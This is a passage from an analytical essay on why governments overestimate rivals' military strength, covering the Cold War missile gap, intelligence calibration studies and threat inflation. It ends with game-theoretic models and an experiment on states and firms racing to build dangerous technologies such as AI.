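The agencies also greatly overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. American estimates of the blast pressure the silos could withstand ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. In 1979 the strongest silos were built to withstand 1,500, and only 334 of the 1,398 silos were that strong. Another 580, or 41 percent, could withstand no more than 150. The overestimates made the balance between the two sides look worse for the United States. In 1978 the agencies calculated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, while Podvig puts the number for 1979 at about 300.

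The Soviet Union did have more and larger ICBMs than the United States, and it was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. But in 1980 the United States still led in long-range nuclear warheads of all kinds, by about 9,200 to 6,000. The agencies themselves judged that year that the American submarine force and bomber force could each destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. A Soviet attack on the silos would have been close to suicidal even if Soviet missiles had been as accurate as Americans feared.

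The supposed window of vulnerability nonetheless helped win support for a new ICBM, the MX, and a new submarine missile, the Trident II. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be vulnerable to such an attack. In 1985 US intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the circular error of one of the main Soviet missiles from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the Soviet figure.

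Podvig also argues that the Soviets wanted missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, rather than the ability to strike first. He points to their heavy spending on mobile missiles, early warning and radiation-resistant electronics, and to a guided warhead project that they did not take as far as deployment in those years. His evidence on intentions is weaker than his evidence on accuracy, which comes from the Soviets' own tests. A government that wanted the option of striking first would also want its missiles to survive, and the Soviets kept improving accuracy, reaching 220 metres in 1988.

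### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

An early scare about artificial intelligence concerned Japan, an American ally. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The next year, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in a popular book that Japan could take the lead in computing.

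In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a plan for a five-year, $600 million Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised a driverless land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The Japanese project helped the agency make its case to Congress. But DARPA had funded AI research since the 1960s and had its own reasons to want more of it, so the scare probably affected the programme's size and timing more than its existence.

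The Japanese built working parallel machines, but by 1992 ordinary commercial processors had improved so much that there was little demand for specialised ones, and the ministry offered the project's software free. DARPA's programme also fell short of its promises, and the agency gave up on its driverless vehicle after slow runs on test roads. Japan had published its goals, and some Americans treated them as a forecast, so secrecy had little to do with this overestimate.

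### Overcorrection and the missing base rate

American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces switched between too low and too high several times. Intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet bomb too late and then credited the Soviets with bombs they did not have. They forecast far too many ICBMs until 1961, but from 1963 their longer-term forecasts were too low. In the 1970s they began to expect new weapons too soon.

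The evidence for overcorrection is strongest for the 1970s. The CIA's 1989 review found that analysts had used the rapid missile buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, but the Soviets never again built at that pace. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would replace over 90 percent of their long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but they replaced less than 60 percent. In 1985 the agencies predicted that nearly the whole ICBM force would be new within a decade, and by early 1989 about 10 percent of it was new.

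It is less clear that embarrassment over the missile gap caused the low forecasts of the 1960s. The agencies had good reason to reduce their near-term figures in 1963, because the Soviets had interrupted deployment. The agencies also overestimated Soviet missile defences, describing a possible force of up to 7,000 launchers in the late 1960s, whereas the Soviets later accepted a treaty limit of 100. Analysts who had become afraid of exaggerating would presumably have been cautious about defences too.

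Some reversals would happen even if nobody were trying to make up for the last mistake. A forecaster who assumes a rival will keep up its recent pace will underestimate it when it speeds up and overestimate it when it slows down.

These cases do not give a base rate, the share of all estimates that turn out too high or too low. Historians chose them because something had gone wrong, usually something that had cost a great deal or caused a political fight. Most of the cases also come from one country's estimates of one rival. More famous cases would not help, because nobody has counted the ordinary forecasts to compare them with.

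It is difficult to count how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low. Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, wrote that audiences always asked him for the estimates' score and that his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". The October 1963 estimate was too high for 1965 and too low for 1969, so it could count as either kind of error. A correct total can also hide mistakes. In the mid-1970s the agencies' range for the number of Soviet nuclear weapons included the true figure only because two errors offset each other. The agencies expected new missiles too soon, and they expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they actually did.

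The CIA's 1989 review includes a small count that does not depend on which cases became famous. Of 17 Soviet weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six about on time and one early. If errors in each direction were equally likely and independent, the chance that at least ten of the eleven wrong forecasts would be too early is about 0.6 percent. The forecasts were not fully independent, because the same analysts often applied the same assumptions to several weapons, but the agencies were probably biased towards early dates in those years.

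But the count includes only weapons that somebody had predicted, so it leaves out complete surprises, which are underestimates by definition. In a 1976 review, for example, the CIA acknowledged that the agencies had not foreseen the extensive rebuilding of Soviet silos, or how much more weight the new missiles in them could carry.

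## Why do governments believe in gaps that do not exist?

In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies had much the same evidence on Soviet ICBMs but produced three different forecasts for mid-1963: 700 launchers from the Air Force, 400 from the CIA and 200 from the Army and Navy. The Soviets had 91. The forecasts differed in the direction the services' budget interests would suggest, but all three were more than double the actual number, including the one from the services that stood to gain from a low number.

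Scholars' explanations for false gaps predict different things. If false gaps come from how people think, analysts with no stake in the answer should make the same mistakes as everyone else. If they come from the interests of organisations, each organisation's errors should favour its own budget. If politicians are mainly responsible, public claims should be more alarming than the secret estimates behind them. If rivals cause false gaps by bluffing or hiding, the worst errors should occur where analysts depend on what the rival chooses to show. If planners are only being cautious, their private estimates should be lower than the threat they prepare for.

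### Assuming that the rival thinks as you do

Mirror-imaging means filling gaps in the evidence by assuming that a rival will act as one's own side would. In The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the historian Kyle Balzer argues that American analysts did this with both bombers and missiles. They expected a large Soviet fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States was building one, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. They then estimated, based on American industry, that Soviet factories could make 500 missiles a year. Balzer cites Lawrence Freedman, who found that analysts often settled doubtful points with an "American analogue", and that neither the evidence nor past experience justified the production figure.

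Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Soviet leaders feared a rearmed Germany with nuclear weapons more than they wanted to threaten North America. The Soviet army's Ground Forces, which controlled the long-range missiles until 1960, had no interest in using them against another continent. From 1945 to the early 1960s, Moscow spent more on air defence than on long-range offensive weapons. Balzer writes that it considered about 200 ICBMs a sufficient deterrent in the early 1960s, which is consistent with the force levelling off at 209 launchers.

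Mirror-imaging explains the estimates made a few years later less well. In 1964 the agencies forecast far too few Soviet ICBMs for 1970, and an analyst who had assumed that Moscow would copy Washington would have come much closer. Balzer sees a different kind of mirror-imaging in this period, because McNamara hoped Soviet leaders would come to share his view that neither side could gain from seeking superiority. Balzer may be right about McNamara, but if the term covers both expecting the Soviets to build as much as the Americans and expecting them to stop early, it can explain almost any mistake in hindsight.

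Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, although they did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles. Since the evidence was so similar, the difference in their estimates must have come from the analysts' assumptions or the pressures on them.

### Overconfidence and false positives

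In a 2009 article, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon treated the missile gap as a case of "biased overestimation". He and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman define a bias as a tendency to err in one direction more often than the other, so a run of high estimates may be evidence of bias, though a single one is not. Nearly all the American forecasts for mid-1961 were too high, whichever agency made them. But most of them rested on the same belief that a country testing a missile would soon deploy it, so they were hardly independent.

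Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that almost all the biases psychologists have recently documented favour suspicion and aggression in a conflict. One is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances. Jones and Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess the writers' real views. Their guesses followed the essays even when they knew that the writers had been told which side to take. An analyst who makes this error about a rival will treat each new weapon as proof of hostile aims and attribute any restraint to necessity.

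Other biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list do not explain false gaps well. People usually overrate their own abilities and prospects, and they cite research suggesting that leaders often overrate their own military power before a war. Such leaders would be more likely to miss a real gap than to imagine a false one. Kahneman and Renshon call both errors hawkish because both can make conflict more likely, but the errors involve opposite beliefs about who is ahead.

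Direct evidence on how officials judge uncertainty was scarce until recently. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. All were taking courses at military colleges run by Canada, the United States and NATO, or at Norway's school for defence intelligence. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 judgments in total. Most of the statements concerned present facts, and the rest were forecasts that Friedman scored later.

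Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. This overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups surveyed, among civilians as well as officers.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.250. An official who says 90 percent and is right 57 percent of the time scores 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true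 more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence raised their scores more than their knowledge lowered them.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why estimates of a rival are too high, because an analyst can also be overconfident that a threat is small. A second experiment is more relevant to false gaps. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Instead, they added up to 110 percent on average and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions, which means officials tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were given was true.

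Governments would be prone to see false gaps if they mostly ask whether a rival has a weapon and seldom ask whether it lacks one. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. He suggests that analysts who assess several explanations side by side are less likely to make this kind of mistake.

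He also tested a remedy by having a random subset of officials first read a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took them two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250, so they still did worse than that, but reading the account closed about two-fifths of the distance. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

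It is unclear how far these results apply to finished intelligence. Officials put less effort into a survey than into their work, and many people work on an estimate. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident, and another of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation that found them overconfident at first but improved later. The drafters of the missile estimates don't fit the pattern of overconfidence very well either, since they described their evidence as fragmentary. The people who read the estimates may have been more overconfident than the drafters.

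Biased thinking can also lead governments to dismiss a real threat. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), a study by the Dutch institute HCSS, drew on interviews with 44 high-level officials and concluded that cognitive biases had led decision-makers to dismiss signs that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, recalled that three out of four of his advisers thought Putin was bluffing. The question they faced was whether Russia would attack, so a simple tendency to say yes should have helped them.

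### Who gains from a high figure

The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, consistently forecast the most Soviet ones. Companies can have a similar interest. According to the Arms Control Association, the government often has firms assess foreign missile defences when those same firms could then win contracts to overcome them. Companies that sell AI to armed forces are in a similar position.

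In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman argues that interests like these cause more threat inflation than faulty perception does. A weapons programme benefits a few people, while its costs are spread over everyone. A $1 billion missile costs each American about $3, too little to justify studying Soviet rocketry, but it may support thousands of jobs in a few congressional districts. The people with most to gain therefore produce most of the information about the threat. By his account, governments often choose a policy first and then find a threat to justify it.

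He thinks scholars blame misperception too readily because that explanation flatters them. If leaders misjudge threats by mistake, they need scholars to correct them, and better analysis threatens nobody's budget. Dishonesty is also harder to study because people hide it. This is a fair warning, but it could apply to him too, since Cato has long argued for a smaller military and an account that blames the security establishment supports that position.

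The theory allows for a service to play down a threat that justifies a rival service's spending when budgets are tight, as the Army and Navy seem to have done in 1960. Benjamin Friedman adds that each service's share of the defence budget has stayed about the same since the Kennedy administration. That gives all the services a reason to argue for a larger total and little reason to attack one another's claims. A dissent like the Army's would therefore be less likely.

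But self-interest does not explain all of the services' forecasts. Between February and August 1960, the Army and Navy cut their forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 by nearly two-thirds. Their interests had not changed, but a search for launch sites had found almost none. Their forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the true number, although an accurate forecast would have served them better. In 1964 even the Air Force forecast several hundred too few Soviet ICBMs for 1970, although it had strong reasons to want a high figure.

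In both years the Air Force gave the highest forecast. Self-interest therefore explains fairly well where each service stood relative to the others, but the size of their common error came mostly from shared assumptions. The CIA complicates this a little, because it had no missiles to buy and still forecast 400. Benjamin Friedman would answer that independent agencies drift towards the military's view, partly to avoid standing alone. That may be true of the CIA, but it can't explain the Army and Navy, which were willing to disagree with the Air Force.

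### Secrets and public debate

Many political scientists expect democracies to be good at exposing false alarms, because voters bear the consequences and critics can challenge the evidence. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asks why the United States failed to do this before it invaded Iraq in 2003.

Part of his answer is that the White House decides which secrets to release. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, State Department analysts rejected the view that the aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion. Bush had also stated as fact that Iraq had chemical weapons, although a Defense Intelligence Agency report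 circulating at the time said there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing them.

The White House also shifted the debate away from whether the United States could contain Iraq. Most experts thought it could, so that argument would have been hard to win. Officials asked instead whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans directly or arm terrorists who would. People with settled views on containment had not formed views on this threat, and many who had opposed a war now supported one. Critics struggled to be heard. In two weeks of network television news in early 2003, only 4 percent of the 393 people quoted were Americans expressing doubts about the policy.

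Kaufmann holds that the false claims about Iraq did not come from intelligence agencies' mistakes, whereas Jeffrey Friedman treats the tubes as an analysts' error. Both can be partly right, because most of the agencies misread the tubes and officials then removed the doubts of those who had read them correctly. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offers competing explanations of why the debate failed. Kaufmann concedes that one case can't show how common such failures are.

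His argument needs some changes to fit the 1950s. Eisenhower also controlled the secret intelligence, but he wanted to spend less, and keeping the U-2 flights secret meant he couldn't use his best evidence in public. The alarm came from the Air Force, its friends in Congress and an opposition party looking for an issue. Secrecy damaged the debate in both periods, but while it helped the president exaggerate a threat in 2002, it made it harder for Eisenhower to play one down.

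In a recorded conversation published by the JFK Library, Kennedy suggested that the Eisenhower administration had itself helped to spread the idea of a missile gap. Secretary of Defense McElroy's statements to the Senate in 1959 support this view. Unlike in the Iraq case, the claim of a missile gap was already wrong before politicians took it up, though they left out the doubts about it.

### Bluffing, hiding and buying insurance

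A rival's incentive to exaggerate or hide its strength depends partly on whether it expects to be attacked or plans to attack. A weak state that wants to deter an enemy gains by seeming strong, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. A state gains by hiding what it has if it hopes to win by surprise or fears that its enemy will develop a counter to a new weapon. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of rival they face.

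A boast about missiles is weak evidence because a government without them also has a reason to boast. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a large missile force. A rival with such a force would boast about it nine times in ten, and one without it would boast six times in ten. After hearing the boast, the analyst should raise the probability only to about 27 percent (0.18 divided by 0.66). A test flight is better evidence because it is hard to fake, but it shows only that the missile works. The Soviet tests were real, and they misled American analysts more than the boasts did.

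A lack of evidence is just as hard to interpret. If a rival would look the same from outside whether or not it had hidden missiles, finding none should not change an analyst's mind. Analysts could reasonably apply this argument to the Soviet Union before satellites had covered much of the country, but it became increasingly weak afterwards.

Cautious planning can make a government act as if it believed in a gap when it does not. A planner who thinks a Soviet lead is unlikely may still buy missiles as insurance against one. This explains some of the buildups, but not the beliefs. If planners are only being cautious, they should say in private that the worst case is improbable. The Army's intelligence chief did so in 1960, but the senators who told the public that the Soviets were already ahead did not.

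Readers can easily confuse what a rival could do with what it is likely to do. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years. The next year's National Intelligence Estimate covered both what those countries "could" do and what they would most likely do, but, as the Arms Control Association points out, it put the "could" judgments first. Its opening example was that Iran could test an ICBM able to reach many parts of the United States in the second half of the next decade. Iran tested no such missile in those years. The example described only what Iran could do, but a busy reader could easily have taken it for a forecast.

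Caution also adds up when several people apply it in turn. If an analyst reports the high end of a range, and a planner mistakes it for a best guess and adds a margin of 50 percent, the final estimate is of a larger force than either of them expects to face.

### The problem of hindsight

All these explanations start from cases in which somebody was wrong, and critics of threat inflation know how those cases ended. A Cato Institute essay claims that in recent decades every threat Americans came to accept as significant was then "unwisely inflated". A claim this broad suggests that its author may be judging past officials by what they could not have known. Kahneman and Renshon admit that hindsight may affect their own approach, since it is easy to find flaws in decisions that turned out badly. They also admit that nobody can prove that a bias caused any particular decision.

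Kaufmann proposes four signs of inflation, most of which an observer can look for at the time:

- claims more alarming than disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another;
- stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence;
- circular arguments, such as using a rival's hostile intentions to prove that it has weapons and the weapons to prove the intentions.

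Readers can check for a pattern of worst-case answers without knowing the correct ones. If honest analysts land at the alarming end of the range on one question in three, they will do so on four unrelated questions in a row only about one time in 81. By these standards, the drafters of the missile estimates look mistaken but mostly honest. The Strategic Air Command officers who explained the missing missiles by supposing that monasteries concealed them look much worse, even to someone who doesn't know that the monasteries were empty.

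The signs should also help with disputes that historians cannot yet settle from archives. The Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, argued in 2022 that Americans were usually judging China by dire estimates of its capabilities and intentions. Tilden (2026), in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes a widespread belief that the United States suffers from a "deterrence gap" because Russia and China have more low-yield, regional-range nuclear weapons. Tilden objects less to the count of weapons than to the conclusion drawn from it. A country can have fewer of these weapons than its rivals and still be just as able to deter an attack.

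Some of these explanations are more vulnerable than others to the charge of hindsight. The calibration study is the least vulnerable, because its officials gave probabilities before seeing the answers and Friedman randomly assigned the two versions of each question. The case for organisational interest is also fairly strong, since the services' disagreements were in writing in August 1960, before anyone knew who was right. Kaufmann's account of withheld dissents is fairly strong too, because the dissents already existed when the administration withheld them. Mirror-imaging is more doubtful, because historians tend to notice it only when the rival turns out to be different. The attribution error is plausible but hard to detect in a document.

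### What would help

Better intelligence can correct a false belief that comes from missing evidence, as the satellites did in 1961. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recommends vigorously collecting intelligence on rivals' capabilities and intentions and assessing it soberly. Assessment is the harder task when analysts' assumptions are wrong. From the late 1960s James Schlesinger and Andrew Marshall, two strategists at RAND, studied how Soviet organisations and budgets limited what Moscow could do, instead of assuming that it would promptly answer each American move. Schlesinger became Secretary of Defense in 1973, and Marshall later ran a new Pentagon office that compared the two sides. The Strategy Bridge article credits this work with making assessments more reliable, but the National Intelligence Estimates still substantially exaggerated the pace of Soviet weapons programmes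 from 1974 to 1986.

Overconfidence seems quick to reduce. Jeffrey Friedman scored the officials in his study and gave them individual feedback in about twenty minutes for each group, and he thinks agencies could automate the process. The attribution error is harder to correct. Kahneman and Renshon report that students who had learned about it kept making it. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of the other players in a game became more suspicious of them. Thinking harder about a rival's intentions may therefore make matters worse, unless the analyst also learns about the rival's circumstances.

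Training and satellites will not change the mind of someone who gains from a high estimate. Kaufmann would limit political control of the agencies by reducing the number of political appointees and giving agency heads longer terms. Benjamin Friedman doubts that anyone can remove interests from defence policy. He would instead strengthen opposing interests through caps on military spending, less secrecy, and rules against paying for wars with borrowed money. The caps would make the services compete, which would give some of them a reason to question the threats that others cite.

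The Army and Navy had such a reason in 1960, and their dissent proved closer to the truth than the other forecasts. But it changed few minds until the photographs supported it. Although the photographs ended the belief in the gap, the Air Force kept asking for more missiles.

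## Does uncertainty about a rival's progress make a race worse?

A planner with no bias and no budget to defend may still build more weapons because the estimate of the rival is vague. The two examples below show how. Their numbers are invented, except for a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which comes from the American estimate of September 1961.

### Illustration 1: building against an uncertain force

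Suppose a planner wants to match a rival's force missile for missile, and considers being one missile short nine times as bad as having one too many. The same ratio gave a 10 percent threshold for deciding whether to arm at all. Here, the planner adds missiles until the chance of still being short falls to 10 percent, which means building to the 90th percentile of the estimate of the rival's force.

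If the rival's force is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 200 missiles, the planner builds 181. If the range is 10 to 25, the planner builds about 24.

More than half of that difference comes from the wide range's higher midpoint. With an estimate of 100 to 110, which has the same midpoint as 10 to 200, the planner would build 109 missiles, so the extra uncertainty alone adds 72.

This result depends on the nine-to-one ratio. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the planner builds to the midpoint, 105, however wide the range is. If an unneeded missile is three times as bad as a missing one, uncertainty lowers the force to about 58. The illustration also assumes that each missing missile does as much harm as the last, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons. A state that can already destroy its rival's cities in retaliation may lose little by being 50 missiles short. The illustration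 further assumes that the rival does not respond.

### Illustration 2: rivals who overestimate each other

Now suppose both sides respond to each other. Each wants a force of *g* for its own reasons, plus *a* times the force it believes the other side has, and each believes the other's force is *m* times its actual size. If they keep adjusting, both forces settle at *g*/(1 − *am*).

If a is 0.6 and both sides perceive each other accurately, each ends up with 2.5g. If both overestimate by 40 percent, each ends up with 6.25g. If both overestimate by 70 percent, the product of a and m is 1.02, so each side responds to every addition by the other with a slightly larger one, and no stable level exists.

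Overestimates raise force levels more than underestimates of the same size lower them. If both sides underestimated by 40 percent, they would settle at about 1.6g. If half of all pairs overestimated by 40 percent and half underestimated by 40 percent, the average force would be 3.9g, compared with 2.5g if all perceived accurately.

The large increases occur only when both sides overestimate. If only one does, by 40 percent, it settles at 3.7g and its rival at 3.2g. The missile gap was closer to this one-sided case, because Khrushchev knew he was behind. The error also has to last. If two sides at 2.5g begin to overestimate each other by 40 percent, they take four rounds of adjustment to get halfway to 6.25g. If a round is an annual budget, good intelligence in the first few years prevents much of the increase.

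*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) covers a more general version of the arms race equations that Lewis Richardson devised after looking at the causes of the two world wars. In Richardson's version, a rival's arms push a country's own arms up (fear), and the cost of keeping them pulls its arms down (restraint). Arms levels settle if the product of the two countries' restraint terms is greater than the product of their fear terms. Faria and Martynyuk add a time lag and show that a long enough one makes arms levels swing back and forth even when this condition holds. They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

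That conclusion is too strong if each country lags only in seeing its rival's force. In their equations, each country also reacts late to the size of its own force, and that lag unsettles the balance. If each side in the illustration knew its own force immediately and saw only its rival's force late, the two forces would still settle, however long the lag.

### A race in which speed costs safety

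A state that believes it is hopelessly behind may give up, but the second illustration assumes that a state always arms more when it thinks its rival has more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for giving up in a model of two states competing to build a dangerous new military technology, and examines how much safety each state will sacrifice to win.

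Each state starts with a research capability, drawn at random between zero and some upper limit, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and its advantage grows with the decisiveness of the race, d. A state with a lead in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d × lead)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when d is 1, 73 percent when d is 10, and 99 percent when d is 50.

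The winner then uses the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, both get 0. At an enmity of 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. At an enmity near 0, it hardly cares who wins. More safety therefore makes winning more valuable but less likely.

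Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three information conditions:

- no information, in which a state does not know even its own capability;
- private information, in which each state knows its own capability but only the odds on its rival's;
- public information, in which both states know both capabilities.

Under the first two conditions, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless there is no risk at all. If a small lead hardly affects who wins, a state has little reason to cut corners to gain one. With public information, this does not always hold, but an extremely decisive race is still more dangerous than one decided by luck.

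Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and took more risks. The war probably also explains much of this change, since governments at war tend to spend more and publish less whether or not a race has become more decisive.

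### Why disclosure can calm rivals or inflame them

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose both states know the capability gap between them. The laggard can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety, but this is worthwhile only while its safety level stays above (1 − enmity) times the leader's, which is the laggard's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader cuts its own safety just enough to make overtaking no longer worthwhile. The leader's safety level then equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It can therefore be completely safe when the gap is wide, but gives up nearly all its safety as the gap approaches zero.

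If capabilities are secret, a state can respond only to its own capability, not to the gap. In this extreme case, its safety level is its capability divided by (1 + enmity), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak states therefore take more risks than strong ones, which are careful because they will probably win anyway.

The table applies the two formulas to three pairs of states, with enmity at 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Chance of disaster if secret | Chance of disaster if public |
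| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 37% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 84% | 78% |

The leader is equally strong in the first two rows, and under secrecy it takes the same moderate risk against either rival. Disclosure removes that risk if the rival turns out to be weak and more than doubles it if the rival turns out to be close behind. In the third row, both states are weak, and the race is already dangerous under secrecy because neither knows that the other is weak too.

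Whether disclosure helps on average depends on decisiveness, d. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous than disclosure when d is below 6 and less dangerous when d is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, so a race need not be very decisive for disclosure to do harm. But the harm does not keep growing as d rises. In the extreme case, the formulas above give an average risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are secret or public.

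A race in which states have no information, even about their own strength, is never more dangerous than one in which they keep their progress secret. A state that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it is reluctant to do so. Few governments know so little about their own programmes, so this case is mainly a benchmark.

Uncertainty about the technology itself can also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence. In the model, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build it makes a mutual pause rational under more conditions, because neither state is sure there is anything to win.

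In a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*), a lagging state gambles on a risky technology when it is close to the leader and the two are highly hostile. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. This is a second reason to expect close races between enemies to be dangerous.

### Where false beliefs come in

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states under secrecy are uncertain about a rival's capability, but they know the true odds, so they are not wrong on average. A perceived capability gap is a different problem because the state's belief is mistaken, but one can add such a belief to the model. Suppose the leader in the table's first row, with a capability of 1.2, wrongly believes that its rival has reached 1.1. It cuts its safety in response and runs an 89 percent risk of disaster, when it would have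 run no risk had it known its rival's true capability. If it believes the rival is slightly ahead, at 1.3, the risk is 99 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to four historical cases. They rate two as high-risk: the ICBM race, which was secret and lopsided, and the space race, which was public and close. They rate the other two as low-risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states know they are far behind and do not race, and South Africa's bomb programme, which stayed hidden and so did not provoke a race.

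In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the ICBM race, Khrushchev hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. But he could not prove his boasts, so the Americans remained uncertain, feared they were behind and built quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. This overstates the effect of the false belief, since McNamara kept to his plan for 1,000 Minutemen after the missile gap had been disproved. Their model also concerns accidents caused by rushing a new technology, whereas most of the missile buildup consisted of ordering more of an existing weapon design.

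South Africa is also a poor fit. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so South Africa had no close competitor in a race to build the first one. The space race fits better. Eisenhower had given the American satellite little priority, but after Sputnik he pushed it forward, and the United States launched one within four months. However, all four cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it.

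### How people behave when they can see the score

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people online to play a race game in pairs, with each player in the role of a technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

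The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

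These rules strongly tempt players to choose Unsafe. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each on average. Two who always choose Unsafe earn about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. However, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race against a Safe player finishes half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. That single move is worth about 99 units on average, even in the riskiest group.

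Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Neither of their two main preregistered predictions held. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rate was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict who would play Unsafe, and they did not. After seeing how people played, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two.

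Their main findings therefore come from looking for patterns afterwards. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rivals. In a race with an average gap, if a player has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe, the regression puts that chance at about 65 percent if the rival chose Unsafe instead. This is an association and may not be an effect of the rival's move, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

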